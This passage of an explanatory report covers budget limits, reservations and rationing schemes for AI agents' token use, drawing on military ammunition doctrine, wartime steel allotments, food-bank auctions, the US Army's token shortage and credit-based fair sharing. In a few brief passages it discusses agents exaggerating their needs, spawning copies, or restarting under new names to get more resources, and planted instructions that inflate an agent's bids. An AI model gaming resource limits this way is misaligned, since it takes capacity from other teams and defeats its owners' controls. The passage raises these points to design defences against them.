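In Docker's software, agents that use the same named budget share one wallet. If five sub-agents share a $5 wallet, they can spend about $5 between them, plus any overrun from turns in progress. Docker chose this design because giving each sub-agent its own allowance would multiply the total by the number of sub-agents. An owner who wants separate wallets can give the budgets different names, and can also set a ceiling for the whole run.

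Docker applies a similar idea to time. Its time limit applies to the combined length of all the agents' turns, so ten agents that each work for a minute use ten minutes, even if they work simultaneously. An agent therefore can't get more working time by starting copies of itself, as it could under an ordinary time limit.

A shared budget lets money go to whichever sub-agents need it, but one that overspends or malfunctions can use it up before the others have done much. In a trial with the agent toolkit Rig, Khan let four sub-agents share five cents on a first-come, first-served basis. They stayed within the budget, but one made eleven calls while another made only two. In Docker's software, using up the shared budget also stops the whole run, including sub-agents that have almost finished.

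Separate allotments protect each sub-agent's share but can leave money unused when another sub-agent needs it. If five sub-agents get $1 each, and one needs $1.50 while the others need 60 cents each, the work would cost $3.90 of the $5 total. The program still stops the sub-agent that needs more, even though the other four budgets have $1.60 to spare.

Charging the whole chain allows a compromise in which the owner sets one limit of $5 for the run and a ceiling of $1.50 for each of the five sub-agents. The ceilings add up to $7.50, but the total still can't exceed $5, because every charge also counts against the parent. All five sub-agents in the example could finish. A faulty one could waste at most $1.50, which would leave the other four with 87.5 cents each on average. The owner gives up the guarantee of $1 each, so separate allotments are better when every part of the job must get a fair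 chance to run.

### What the Agent Contracts experiments found

Ye and Tan's best-known result is a 90% reduction in token use. They had a pair of agents work through 70 programming problems twice, once with limits and once without. One agent wrote the code, and the other ran tests and either approved it or asked for changes.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
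| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Agents told about their budget | No | Yes |
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The comparison changed several things at once, so the 90% doesn't measure the effect of a token budget. The 50,000-token limit can't have stopped any of the runs. The 70 runs with the contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so none can have used more than about 30,000. The savings must have come from the smaller number of rounds, the contract's cap of six model calls, or telling the agents about their budget.

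Without the contract, the standard deviation was about 72,700 tokens, more than twice the average. A few runs that used very many tokens probably account for much of the difference. Preventing such runs is a good reason to have limits, but an owner whose agents rarely have them shouldn't expect to save 90%.

The contract may also have hurt the agents' performance, since they solved 37 problems with it and 42 without it. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), so it could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the limits were harmless. A fairer test of the token budget would give both groups the same number of rounds and the same instructions.

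In the second experiment, which tested delegation, a main agent divided 100,000 tokens among three sub-agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Across 50 topics, the allotments never added up to more than the total, but this mainly confirms that the software's check on the sum works. One sub-agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two had been allotted the remaining 60,000 and had used all of it, the total would have been 116,000. The conservation rule limits how many tokens sub-agents are allowed to use, but enforcing that limit requires reserving tokens before each call.

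Ye and Tan also tried tighter and looser limits on 50 logic puzzles. The model solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning. It ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles under the tight limit and 10% under the loose one. Both differences are 16 percentage points, so the shorter time alone could explain the lower score.

### How Khan tested delegation

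Khan's software is a small library in the programming language Rust. It uses a Rust feature that prevents a program from using a value more than once. If a programmer tries to copy a budget, or to spend from the parent's budget after dividing it, the compiler (which turns the code into a working program) rejects the code. The program applies the limit by ordinary subtraction as it runs.

To test what this adds, Khan started three sub-agents at once under one budget. Except in the last row below, each sub-agent tried to make one call with a reservation of 31 units and an actual cost of 23, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Khan ran each version 30 times.

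| Method | Budget | Sub-agents admitted | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Python, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allotments in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allotments in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter in Rust, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

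A lock makes the sub-agents take turns at the counter, so none of them can check the balance while another is claiming part of it. Without the lock, all three saw 60 units free and together spent 69. The three disciplined methods never went over. The last row shows only one unit spent because Khan used a much shorter prompt. The runs were again almost identical, so the results demonstrate how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice.

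When a budget of 60 units was split into separate allotments of 20, no sub-agent could start, because each call had to reserve 31. With shared counters, the same budget let one sub-agent start. Splitting the budget this way is the most extreme case of the stranded-money problem. An owner can avoid it by checking that each allotment covers at least one call before creating the sub-agent.

Khan also found that the unlocked version overspent only when the budget was below 69 units, too little to cover all three calls. A programmer who tests delegation with a large budget will therefore never see the fault, which then appears in real use when the budget is nearly spent. A useful test starts several sub-agents at once with only enough budget for some of them.

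For a single agent, a four-line Python counter matched the Rust library, with no overruns in 30 runs. The counter used the same estimates and made its calls one at a time, so there was nothing for the compiler to prevent. The library is useful mainly for teams that already write in Rust and let agents delegate. Most of the projects in Khan's catalogue of incidents use Python, where a shared counter with a lock gives the same result as long as every programmer remembers to use it.

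### What caution costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, and most calls cost far less. Khan's standard method estimates the size of the input from the text's length in bytes, adds a safety margin for some providers, and assumes the answer will be as long as the limit allows. Khan puts the resulting reservation at four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times but the median was 2.5, so some calls had extremely large reservations relative to their cost.

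Reserving too much for each call can stop an agent before it has spent its budget, even though the extra money returns to the budget after the call. Suppose calls cost 10 cents each, but the program reserves 60. With a $5 budget, an agent that makes one call at a time stops after 45 calls, when it has 50 cents left and can't reserve another 60. With a $1 budget, it stops after five calls, half of what it could have paid for. The large reservations restrict an agent more if it makes many calls at once, because a $5 budget covers only eight reservations at a time.

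In Khan's Rig trial, a single agent had a limit of five cents for 40 small tasks. The program let it do 22, which cost 4.04 cents, and refused the other 18. Reservations averaged 5.6 times the real cost. Without a limit, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents.

The simplest way to make reservations smaller is to lower the output limit for calls that need only a short answer. An adaptive version of Khan's estimate reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost and raised the share of reserved money that calls used from 25.5% to 47.5%. Counting the input tokens exactly brought reservations down to 1.0–1.1 times the cost, but it added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to every call. An agent that makes a hundred calls in a row would take an extra minute and a half to three minutes, which matters little for an overnight job but would annoy a person waiting for an answer.

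Hidden reasoning tokens are the unsolved case because, according to Khan, the ordinary output limit doesn't cover them. The program then has no reliable maximum to reserve, so a call can cost more than its reservation. Reserving a generous amount ties up budget that the call may not use. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost when models used extended reasoning.

Khan recommends using the provider's own control on reasoning first and adding its maximum to the reservation. The amount to add is easy to get wrong. In the configuration Khan tested, the control allowed 1,024 reasoning tokens, which cost about 1.5 cents at $15 per million. The paper reserves 15,360 units for them. By its own definition of the unit, that is about 15 cents, ten times too much. Reserving too little would have let the agent overspend.

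Providers may define their output limits differently, so an owner should test the limit before relying on it. The owner can send the model a hard question with a low output limit and compare the number of output tokens billed with the limit. If the number billed is higher, every reservation for that model has to include reasoning tokens as well.

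## Rationing a scarce pool with quotas and credits

Enforcement keeps each agent within its granted amount, but someone still has to choose those amounts when the agents together need more than is available. Armies have long had this problem with ammunition, and the US Army has a written procedure for it.

### How an army rations ammunition

The procedure compares two rates, which the U.S. Army doctrine manual *Munitions Operations* (2023) defines in rounds per weapon per day. The required supply rate is what a force needs to fight for a set period without limiting its fire. The controlled supply rate is what the supply system can sustain with the available stock, storage space, people and transport.

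Staff in each unit work out the required rate by estimating how many targets they will meet on an average day, which weapons will engage them, and how many rounds that will take. They send the estimate to the headquarters above, which reviews and adjusts it, combines it with those from other units, and passes the total up again. The operations staff of the theatre's Army command compare the final total with everything on hand or due to arrive. If the supply system can't meet it, they set a controlled rate, and the commander decides how much each unit gets according to the mission.

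Suppose the crews of 54 guns each request 40 rounds a day for 10 days. That totals 54 × 40 × 10 = 21,600 rounds, but the command has 13,500. If the crews fired at the requested rate, they would run out early on the seventh day. An even split gives each gun 25 rounds a day. If the commander lets the 18 guns supporting the main attack keep their 40, those guns use 7,200 rounds over the ten days, leaving 6,300 for the other 36, or 17.5 a day each.

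Transport can lower the rate further. If the trucks can bring forward only 1,200 rounds a day, the even rate is about 22, even if the depot has enough shells for a higher rate. With *S* rounds in stock, *T* days to cover, *L* rounds moved per day and *N* guns, the even rate is the smaller of *S*/*T* and *L*, divided by *N*.

A unit may not draw more than its controlled rate without authority from the next higher headquarters. Lower-level commanders can set tighter rates for their own units but not looser ones, and the manual advises them to hold part of their share in reserve. When a brigade requests ammunition, the officer handling the request checks it against the rate and the stock the brigade's own supply company already holds. Before requesting an emergency delivery by air, a unit should try to borrow from its neighbours. Such a request normally exceeds the rate, so it needs approval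 from the theatre command. The manual also tells units not to use emergency requests to bypass the normal procedure, which suggests that some have done so.

Units that expect a cut have a reason to ask for too much. If the command has 1,350 rounds a day and reduces every request by the same fraction, 54 crews that honestly ask for 40 rounds get 25 each. But if 18 of the crews ask for 64, requests total 2,592 rounds and everyone gets 52% of what they asked for, so the crews that exaggerated get 33 rounds each and the honest ones get 21.

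The Army's main protection is the other information headquarters has. Units report daily what they have received, issued and still hold, and munitions managers have software that compares a unit's forecasts with its authorisation. The method of cutting requests also matters. If every gun may draw up to the same ceiling, and any rounds that some crews don't want raise the ceiling for the rest, a crew gains nothing by asking for 64 instead of 40. But an equal ceiling gives the main attack no priority, so the commander has to know which guns matter more.

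### The same arithmetic for agents

A company with 30 coding agents can use the same calculation. If each agent requests 4 million tokens a day over 20 working days, the total is 2.4 billion. If the company has bought only 1.5 billion, an even split gives each agent 2.5 million a day. If ten agents repairing security faults keep their 4 million, the other twenty get 1.75 million a day each.

The provider's rate limit plays the role of the trucks. Suppose the account can process 100,000 tokens a minute and the agents work eight hours a day. They can use at most 48 million tokens a day, or 1.6 million each, although the company has paid for 2.5 million each. Running the agents sixteen hours a day would remove the bottleneck.

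The required rate for a pool should be based on average use, even though the limit on a single run should be much higher. In the worked example from the section on choosing a limit, 1,000 runs with a $25 limit cost $3,420 in total. A team that multiplied the limit by the number of runs would, without meaning to mislead, ask for $25,000, more than seven times what it would use.

Rationing by the gun works because the command knows how many guns there are and a battery can't make more. Agents, however, can multiply in seconds. If each agent gets a quota, a team can double its share by starting twice as many agents, so the company should assign the quota to the team or the task instead.

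A partial supply is also less useful to an agent than to an artillery battery. A battery that gets 25 rounds instead of 40 can still use them to some effect, but an agent that gets 2.5 million tokens for a task that needs 4 million may have nothing usable at the end of the day. If its files and history survive the pause, it can finish the next day, and the 30 agents average about 19 such tasks a day. If the files and history are lost each time, the agents complete none, although the same tokens would have been enough to finish 18 tasks. When work can't be paused safely, the company should admit fewer tasks and give each one enough tokens to finish.

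### Priority ratings and allotments of steel

Another way to ration is to rank the claims and serve the most important first. The United States relied heavily on this for industrial materials early in the Second World War. Suppliers used the priority rating on each order to decide which to fill first, but nobody could tell from the ratings how much steel there was.

The War Production Board, the civilian agency that managed the war economy, had delegated purchasing and the right to issue ratings to the military services and several other agencies, so the officers who wanted the goods also decided how urgent they were. They gave up nothing by assigning a high rating and risked late delivery if they assigned a modest one. As more orders carried the top ratings, those ratings meant less, and officials added AA and AAA ratings above the original A series.

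Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel, and three factories each order 60 with the top priority rating. The first gets 60, the second gets 40, and the third gets none, so its workers and machines stand idle. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, describes the same problem on a national scale. It reports that in the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down for short periods because materials stopped arriving, and that clashing high priorities threatened to choke the whole programme.

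Ratings also did nothing to reduce total demand. In January 1942 the Board added up the services' plans for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimate of about $40 billion for what the economy could make. Industry beat the estimate by 10% but still fell far short of the plans. When the Board's staff examined the claims, they found that supply officers had ordered too many spare parts, overestimated how much steel a tank needed, and set delivery dates much too early. Some goods due in 1942 would have gone into storage for two years. Some shipyards held steel that they couldn't use for eighteen months, while the country was short of escort ships to fight submarines.

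The Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the history, attributes much of this to loyalty and describes how "passionate, tricky, and ill-balanced" men could become on behalf of their own programmes. The Bureau had sided with civilian control in several of these disputes, so its portrait of the supply officers may be unkind, but the figures on plans and output are harder to dismiss.

The Board responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which it published in November 1942. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) reported that the plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminium. Most weapons contained these metals, so controlling them meant controlling much of the rest of production.

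Every quarter, the Board divided the expected supply among fourteen claimant agencies, including the War Department, the Navy Department, the Maritime Commission and the Office of Civilian Supply. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of theirs on to subcontractors, and no one could allot more than they had received. An order to a mill had to carry an allotment number that traced it back to the agency.

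Contractors justified their needs with bills of materials, lists of everything that went into a product. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) counted the metals only in listed forms and shapes, since a shipyard that needs plate can't use the same weight of wire. A token quota may likewise need to specify the model if some work requires a particular one.

Under the plan, the three factories in the example might get 40, 30 and 30 of the 100 tons. Each would know its share before the quarter began and could plan its workforce and other purchases around it. Nobody could issue claims to more steel than was available. An agency that wanted more for tanks had to take it from its own trucks or convince the Board that another agency should have less. Agencies could still exaggerate their needs when they asked for the next quarter's allotment, so the Board had to keep reviewing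 their requests.

The Board also tried to keep claimants from allocating materials to themselves. In August 1942 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have put deliveries of materials to a new rubber agency ahead of all others. A Rubber Director appointed the next month could distribute rubber, but he had to apply to the Board for the scarce materials his factories needed. When he asked for the power to assign those materials himself, the Board's chairman refused.

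It's hard to say how much the plan contributed to wartime production. Output had already risen sharply in 1942, before the plan started, and the Board had also forced the services to cut their programmes. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November, which was about what industry delivered. Allotments work much better when the total is realistic, regardless of who makes them.

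The same inflation is likely wherever an agent, or the person who starts it, can mark a request as "high priority" without giving anything up. Google's Borg system avoided it at the top level by granting no more production-priority quota than a cell could supply. A company can apply a similar limit to tokens by letting each team mark only part of its allotment as urgent. A team that can mark 20 million of its 100 million tokens as urgent has to decide which of its jobs should go first.

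### A currency for donated food

Allotments depend on central planners knowing who needs what. Feeding America, a network of more than 200 US food banks, found that its headquarters staff often didn't. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped redesign its system, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Until 2005, headquarters offered truckloads of donated food to the food banks in turn. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received compared with the need in its area. Headquarters measured the food in pounds, treating a pound of any food as equally valuable. It also couldn't see what each food bank had collected from local donors, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank that already had plenty.

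Under the new system, each food bank receives an income in an invented currency called shares, and those serving more people in need receive more. The food banks use shares to bid for truckloads in sealed auctions, held twice a day. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Each night, the organisation redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. A food bank can save shares for a later load or borrow some, which especially helps small food banks that couldn't otherwise afford a popular load. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody else wants.

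Headquarters deliberately chose not to use dollars. Food banks with rich local donors would have outbid the poorer ones, whereas shares start from need.

The bids showed that cereal and pasta cost many times as much per pound as fresh produce, a difference hidden when food was counted in pounds. Food banks with good local supplies could save up for a few expensive loads, while those short of food bought much larger amounts of the cheap kinds. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that this reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, using bids to measure what food is worth to a food bank. Donations also grew, but all the food banks switched systems at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the auctions.

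Shares discourage exaggeration because a food bank that claims to need everything quickly runs out of them. Credits for computing time would work the same way. Suppose two teams start with 150 credits each and bid for one block of processor time a day. On Monday, team A bids 120 and team B bids 40. A wins and has 30 credits left. Overnight, the 120 credits are split equally between the teams, so A starts Tuesday with 90 and B with 210. If A's job on Monday really was urgent, the credits were well spent. If A was exaggerating, B can now outbid it. No central administrator has to judge whether A's job was urgent.

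### When the bidder is an AI agent

A food bank will still need food next month, so wasting shares hurts it, but an agent may exist for only one task. If the agent only tries to finish that task and has no use for leftover credits, its best strategy is to bid everything it has, even for a trivial job. Borrowing makes this worse, because the agent will be gone when the debt is due. The team should therefore hold the credits, since it has other tasks that need them, and should be responsible for any debt its agents leave.

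An agent's income must also depend on something the agent can't change. A food bank can't raise its income just by claiming greater need. If a company gave agents credits based on how difficult or urgent they said their tasks were, an agent could exaggerate its need to get more credits, and the bidding would no longer correct for it. A person can instead set a task's value before the agent starts. Credits for sub-agents should come out of the parent's balance.

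Many misstatements will be unintentional. The five models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how much more of their budget they would need. Suppose an agent buys 2 million tokens for a task that takes 4 million. Halfway through, it must bid for 2 million more, and the team loses the work already done if the bid fails. The team may then bid very high to save work it would never have started if it had known the task would take 4 million tokens. Software that bids based on logged token use for similar tasks would avoid much of this and make dishonest estimates less useful.

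Planted instructions can also distort the bids. An agent that reads text calling its task an emergency may spend a month's credits in an afternoon. A cap on credits per task would limit the loss to that task's share, but the auction would still process the bid like any other.

Auctions take time as well. An agent that calls a model every few seconds can't wait for a sale held twice a day, so a company would have to sell capacity in larger blocks, such as the next morning's processor time, and let the winning team divide it. An auction is also not much use if a winner gets only part of what its task requires, so the seller should offer blocks large enough for a whole task, just as Feeding America sells a whole truckload.

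Quotas and credits are worth the trouble mainly in a large organisation where many teams regularly compete for compute and no manager can compare their work. If only three teams share a cluster, they can agree on how to divide it in a meeting.

### How the US Army ran out of tokens

The US Army recently offered tokens without rationing them. In May 2025 it opened a service that lets soldiers and civilian staff use language models from several companies through a platform called Ask Sage. The Army said in its announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), that its Chief Information Officer had bought a limited number of tokens. After a free 30-day trial, Army organisations could buy their own under a contract worth up to $49 million, with five years to place orders.

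The word "unlimited" first appeared in a related deal that Ask Sage (2025) announced in June 2025. The agreement, worth $10 million in its first year, promised unlimited access for the Pentagon's combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

In May 2026 the Army's CIO announced unlimited tokens too. By the middle of June the CIO's pool was empty and the limits were back. The news came from an internal email that WIRED obtained and that, according to Suhy, went to researchers and engineers at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command. According to passages quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* (2026), tokens were available again at current levels, but nobody knew whether the pool would be refilled after 1 October, when the US government's financial year begins. An employee told WIRED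 that the Army had apparently "burned through the whole year of tokens for just one service".

Each user had started with at least 200,000 tokens a month. Anyone who used them up automatically got more, so the allowance wasn't a limit. IBTimes UK also reports that people who rarely used the platform got reminders to use it. All of this encouraged more use, and the only hard limit was the size of the shared pool.

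After WIRED's report appeared, an Army representative confirmed that use was high and presented this as evidence of demand for the tools, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Армия США объявила сотрудникам безлимитный доступ к ИИ, но вскоре вернула ограничения* (2026). The representative also said that the leadership manages the token pools centrally. The Pentagon has continued to widen access since then. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, reported on another secure platform for its staff.

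The many articles about the shortage mostly repeat WIRED's account of one email and one or two employees, so they add little independent evidence. But the email came from inside the Army, and the Army didn't deny it.

### What the 100 million tokens covered

Several reports put the yearly supply at 100 million tokens, which Suhy treats as the allocation for the entire Army. That figure is almost certainly wrong. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) describes the pack as enough for around 200,000 tokens per employee per month, but at that rate 100 million tokens would cover only 500 people for one month, or about 41 people for a year.

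The figure of 100 million tokens looks even stranger given the price. Ask Sage's *Pricing & Sales* offers 2 million tokens a month for $90, or $45 per million, so 100 million would cost $4,500. The Army would hardly announce unlimited access for its whole workforce after such a small purchase when it had a $49 million contract available.

Ask Sage seems to sell its token packs as monthly allowances on yearly contracts. Its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's business software store, offers 200 million tokens a month for $99,000 a year. A contract record collected by Starbridge, which tracks government purchases, shows that in August 2025 the Army ordered an annual subscription with 100 million tokens a month for a single office, listed as ACC/A3. HigherGov, a similar service, describes the main contract as supplying packs and subscriptions to various Army and government offices.

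Most likely, someone mistook the size of a standard pack for the size of the CIO's pool and dropped the words "a month". Starbridge also lists a separate March 2025 order for the CIO's office, but the record doesn't give the number of tokens. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how fast the Army used its supply or how far short it fell.

A monthly pack wouldn't fit the rest of the story either. According to Ask Sage's documentation, tokens refill on the first of each month and unused ones don't carry over. A pack that ran out in mid-June would have been full again on 1 July, and there would have been less reason to worry about October. The CIO's pool may have had different terms, or the money for top-ups may have run out.

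Ask Sage's tokens are also closer to credits than to ordinary tokens. The company charges for both the prompt and the answer at rates that depend on the model, so the same question can use more of a user's balance if a more expensive model answers it. These tokens work like Feeding America's shares, but with fixed prices instead of auctions.

The allotments suit people who ask occasional questions. The agent from the section on overruns, which starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 a turn, would pass 200,000 tokens in its eighth turn if every token it resent counted in full. A run of 306 turns would use nearly 100 million, a month's supply for the office in Starbridge's record. If an organisation sets allotments for chat and then gives the same accounts to agents, ordinary use can exhaust the allotments very quickly.

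### Should tokens be managed like ammunition?

Suhy, chief technology officer of the government contractor Greystones Group, thinks the Army bought tokens as if they were software when it should have treated them like ammunition. In his view, a research command ran out because it had found valuable uses for the tools. The Army then could not distinguish an office tidying up slides from one whose analysis would shape a weapons decision, so it slowed both equally.

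He proposes limits for each type of task as well as each user. He would cap routine drafting but not critical analysis. He would also send simple questions to cheaper models, measure use by user, task and model in near real time, and stop signing contracts that reward high consumption. Finally, he would protect a reserve for emergencies.

This is one contractor's opinion, and his arithmetic depends partly on the mistaken figure of 100 million for the whole Army. The evidence also doesn't fully support his claim that the Army had no way to favour important work. Organisations could buy their own tokens, so an office with a big project and a budget wasn't limited to the CIO's pool, though this is a crude form of allocation because it favours offices with money. The reports don't explain how strict the restored limits were or whether they were the same for everybody.

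The basic argument for allocation by task still holds despite these objections. Suppose a pool of 100 million tokens a month serves 400 office workers who need 200,000 each and 20 engineers whose agents need 2 million each. Together they need 120 million.

| Rule | Each office worker gets | Each engineer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling for everyone, set to use the whole pool | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
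| Engineers' tasks first | 150,000 | 2,000,000 |
| First come, first served | Depends on the date | Depends on the date |

If everyone has the same ceiling, the engineers get half of what they need, and they may get nothing done if their tasks are useless when incomplete. Putting the engineers' tasks first reduces each office worker's allotment by a quarter. Most people would choose the second rule if they knew what everyone was working on.

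An officer can see what kind of gun a battery has, but a request to a language model doesn't reliably show what the work is for. If all 420 people learn that engineering work gets 2 million tokens, and describe their work that way, they will ask for 840 million. Suhy's suggestion that critical analysis should have no cap would repeat the fault of the wartime ratings, because a top category with no limit on its total can absorb the whole supply. Under the Army's ammunition doctrine, the guns in the main attack may have a higher controlled rate than the others, but their supply is still limited.

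A safer version of his idea would give the engineering group an allotment of 40 million and let its managers decide whose work qualifies. If they admit another twenty people with the same needs, everyone in the group gets half as much, so the managers have a good reason to check whether work qualifies. They can also compare the group's use with its output each month if the measurements Suhy wants are in place.

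Suhy's argument about the reminders is stronger. An organisation that judges its success by how many tokens people use can expect them to use more, whether or not the work improves. The officials who sent the reminders may have had an excuse, though. If the tokens were going to lapse at the end of the month, as Ask Sage's usually do, encouraging people to use them cost nothing as long as the pool was large enough. Shells last for years, so an army has no such reason to encourage its gunners to fire more.

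Tokens can also be replenished faster than shells. A vendor with spare capacity can add tokens to an account the same day, whereas factories may need months to make more shells. The Army's token shortage may therefore have been a shortage of money in one office's budget, which a transfer could fix, though a transfer couldn't refill an empty shell depot during a war.

Tokens also cost much less than the time people spend deciding who should have them. At Ask Sage's published price, a monthly allotment of 200,000 tokens is worth $9. If an official paid $54 an hour spends ten minutes considering a request for another allotment, that time costs $9 too. Automatic top-ups were probably sensible for individual users, provided there was a cap on the total. The Army's careful requests and approvals are better reserved for agents, since a single run can cost thousands of dollars.

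## Reserves and allowances for surges

A limit that suits ordinary use can be far too low during a surge. An agent that normally uses 10,000 tokens a minute may need several times as many while it reads a large set of files, and a team repairing a broken payment system may need other teams' processors for an afternoon. Raising everyone's limit to cover these surges would remove most of the protection that limits provide. The operator can instead let agents save unused allowance, let them borrow capacity that others aren't using, or reserve some capacity for emergencies.

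### Saving up allowance

The usual way to let an agent save unused quota is the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers use to control traffic. Its tokens are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket gains permits at a steady rate until it is full. Each unit of use takes out one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait.

Suppose each permit lets an agent process one token of text. The bucket gains *r* = 10,000 permits a minute and holds at most *b* = 200,000. At the start of any period it contains no more than *b*, and over the next *t* minutes it gains no more than *rt*, so the agent's use can't exceed *b* + *rt*. In half an hour, that comes to 200,000 + 10,000 × 30 = 500,000 tokens. An agent working at 50,000 tokens a minute would empty a full bucket in five minutes, then have to slow to 10,000 a minute. The bucket would take twenty idle minutes to refill.

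Anthropic's rate limits use token buckets, which refill continuously instead of resetting at fixed times. With a fixed reset, an agent limited to 500,000 tokens per half hour could use 500,000 just before the reset and 500,000 just after it, for a total of a million in two minutes. The bucket in the example allows at most 220,000 in any two minutes. A small bucket can also reject short bursts that are within the per-minute limit. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so an agent that sends three calls at once can get an error even if it has made no others that minute.

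The bucket must be able to hold enough permits for the largest single request. The agent from the section on overruns sends 202,000 tokens on its 92nd turn. If resent text counts in full, a bucket that holds at most 200,000 permits will never have enough for that request.

A very large bucket brings back the problem of the five late teams, because agents save up permits while the pool's unused capacity is lost. Fifty agents with full buckets can request 10 million tokens at once. The token bucket therefore works best when agents have short bursts at different times. It doesn't replace a budget, because even the bucket in the example lets an agent use 14.6 million tokens in a day.

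### Borrowing from idle neighbours

An agent that needs extra capacity for hours can often get it from other agents that have some to spare. The simplest rule, called max-min fairness, divides the pool again in each round, as evenly as possible, without giving any agent more than it requested.

Because the rule ignores earlier rounds, it can be unfair to lenders. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three users who each contribute one unit to a pool in each of three rounds. Two of them want two units every round. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. All three want six units in total, but the first two get four each and the third gets one. The third user lends out its unit twice but has no claim to extra capacity in the last round.

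*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris et al., OSDI 2023) gives credits to users who lend capacity. Each user has a fair share of the total capacity, and the operator guarantees a fraction α of that share in every round. The rest goes into a common pool, along with any guaranteed capacity that its owner doesn't need. A user spends one credit to borrow one unit from the common pool for one round. It earns a credit when someone borrows a unit it has donated, and also gets free credits each round for the part of its fair share that isn't guaranteed.

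If borrowers want more units than the pool has, the borrower with the most credits gets the next unit. If donors offer more units than borrowers want, the donor with the fewest credits lends first, which gives users with few credits a chance to earn more.

In the paper's example, users A, B and C each have a fair share of two units, one of them guaranteed, and start with six credits:

| Round | Units received by A, B, C | Credits afterwards: A, B, C |
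|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

Every user gets what it asks for in the first three rounds, when C needs only one unit in total. In the last two rounds, the users together ask for more than the pool's six units, and C's credits give it first priority. Each user ends up with eight units. Max-min fairness would have given ten to A, nine to B and five to C.

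Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that Karma never leaves a unit idle while a user wants it, and that no user can increase its total useful allocation by asking for more than it needs. In each round, Karma also maximizes the smallest total any user has received so far. A user can sometimes gain by asking for less than it needs, but by at most 50%, and only if it knows everyone's future demand. With 100 users, a wrong guess could cut its total useful allocation by up to about 98%.

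These proofs cover only the case where α is zero and nobody runs out of credits. They also assume that users are selfish but don't lie just to harm others, though an agent under an attacker's control might.

Karma's evaluation replayed 15 minutes of memory demand from 100 customers of the data platform Snowflake, redividing a shared memory cache every second. Under Karma, the fastest user's throughput was 1.8 times the slowest's, compared with 4.3 times under max-min fairness and 7.8 times with fixed shares. The best-served user received 1.5 times the allocation of the worst-served, down from 4 times under max-min fairness. Both Karma and max-min fairness used about 95% of the memory, so the fairer division didn't waste capacity. Users who had always claimed at least their full share met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand once they started lending what they didn't need.

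In the main test, Karma guaranteed each user only half of its fair share, so the proofs don't apply. Zahedi and Freeman point out that, at such settings, joining Karma's pool can leave a user worse off than keeping its own share.

Suppose two teams share four processors. Each team's fair share is two, one of which is guaranteed. The first team asks for two processors in every round. The second is idle for ten rounds, builds up 20 more credits than the first, then asks for all four processors. For the next ten rounds, the second team gets three processors and the first gets one, although the first never asked for more than its fair share. Over the twenty rounds, the first team gets 30 processor-rounds, compared with 40 if it had kept its two processors out of the pool.

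Setting α to 1 prevents this by guaranteeing each team its whole share. Only the surplus then goes to whoever has the most credits. Vuppalapati and colleagues found that lower values of α made long-run totals more equal, but that even α = 1 was much fairer than max-min fairness. A company whose agents serve waiting customers should probably choose 1 and accept somewhat less equal totals.

Zahedi and Freeman's method, LendRecoup, records what each user has lent and borrowed, and gives lenders priority in getting back what they lent. In their three-user example, the user who had lent twice would get all three units in the last round, so everyone would finish with three. They also prove that no rule can treat users alike, repay lenders in this way, leave nothing idle and make honest reporting of demand the best strategy in every case. LendRecoup guarantees only that lying about demand doesn't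 help a user in the current round.

Neither method accounts for how urgent a job is. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a separate scheme, also based on karma points, in which two users compete for something they can't divide. The one who gives way gains points, and users choose how many to bid, so they can save points for a time when waiting would do more harm. As with Feeding America's shares, this works only if the bidder will still be around to use the points later. The scheme also gives newcomers the average number of points, so an agent that has used all of its points could restart under a new name to get more. This is another reason for the agent's team to hold the points.

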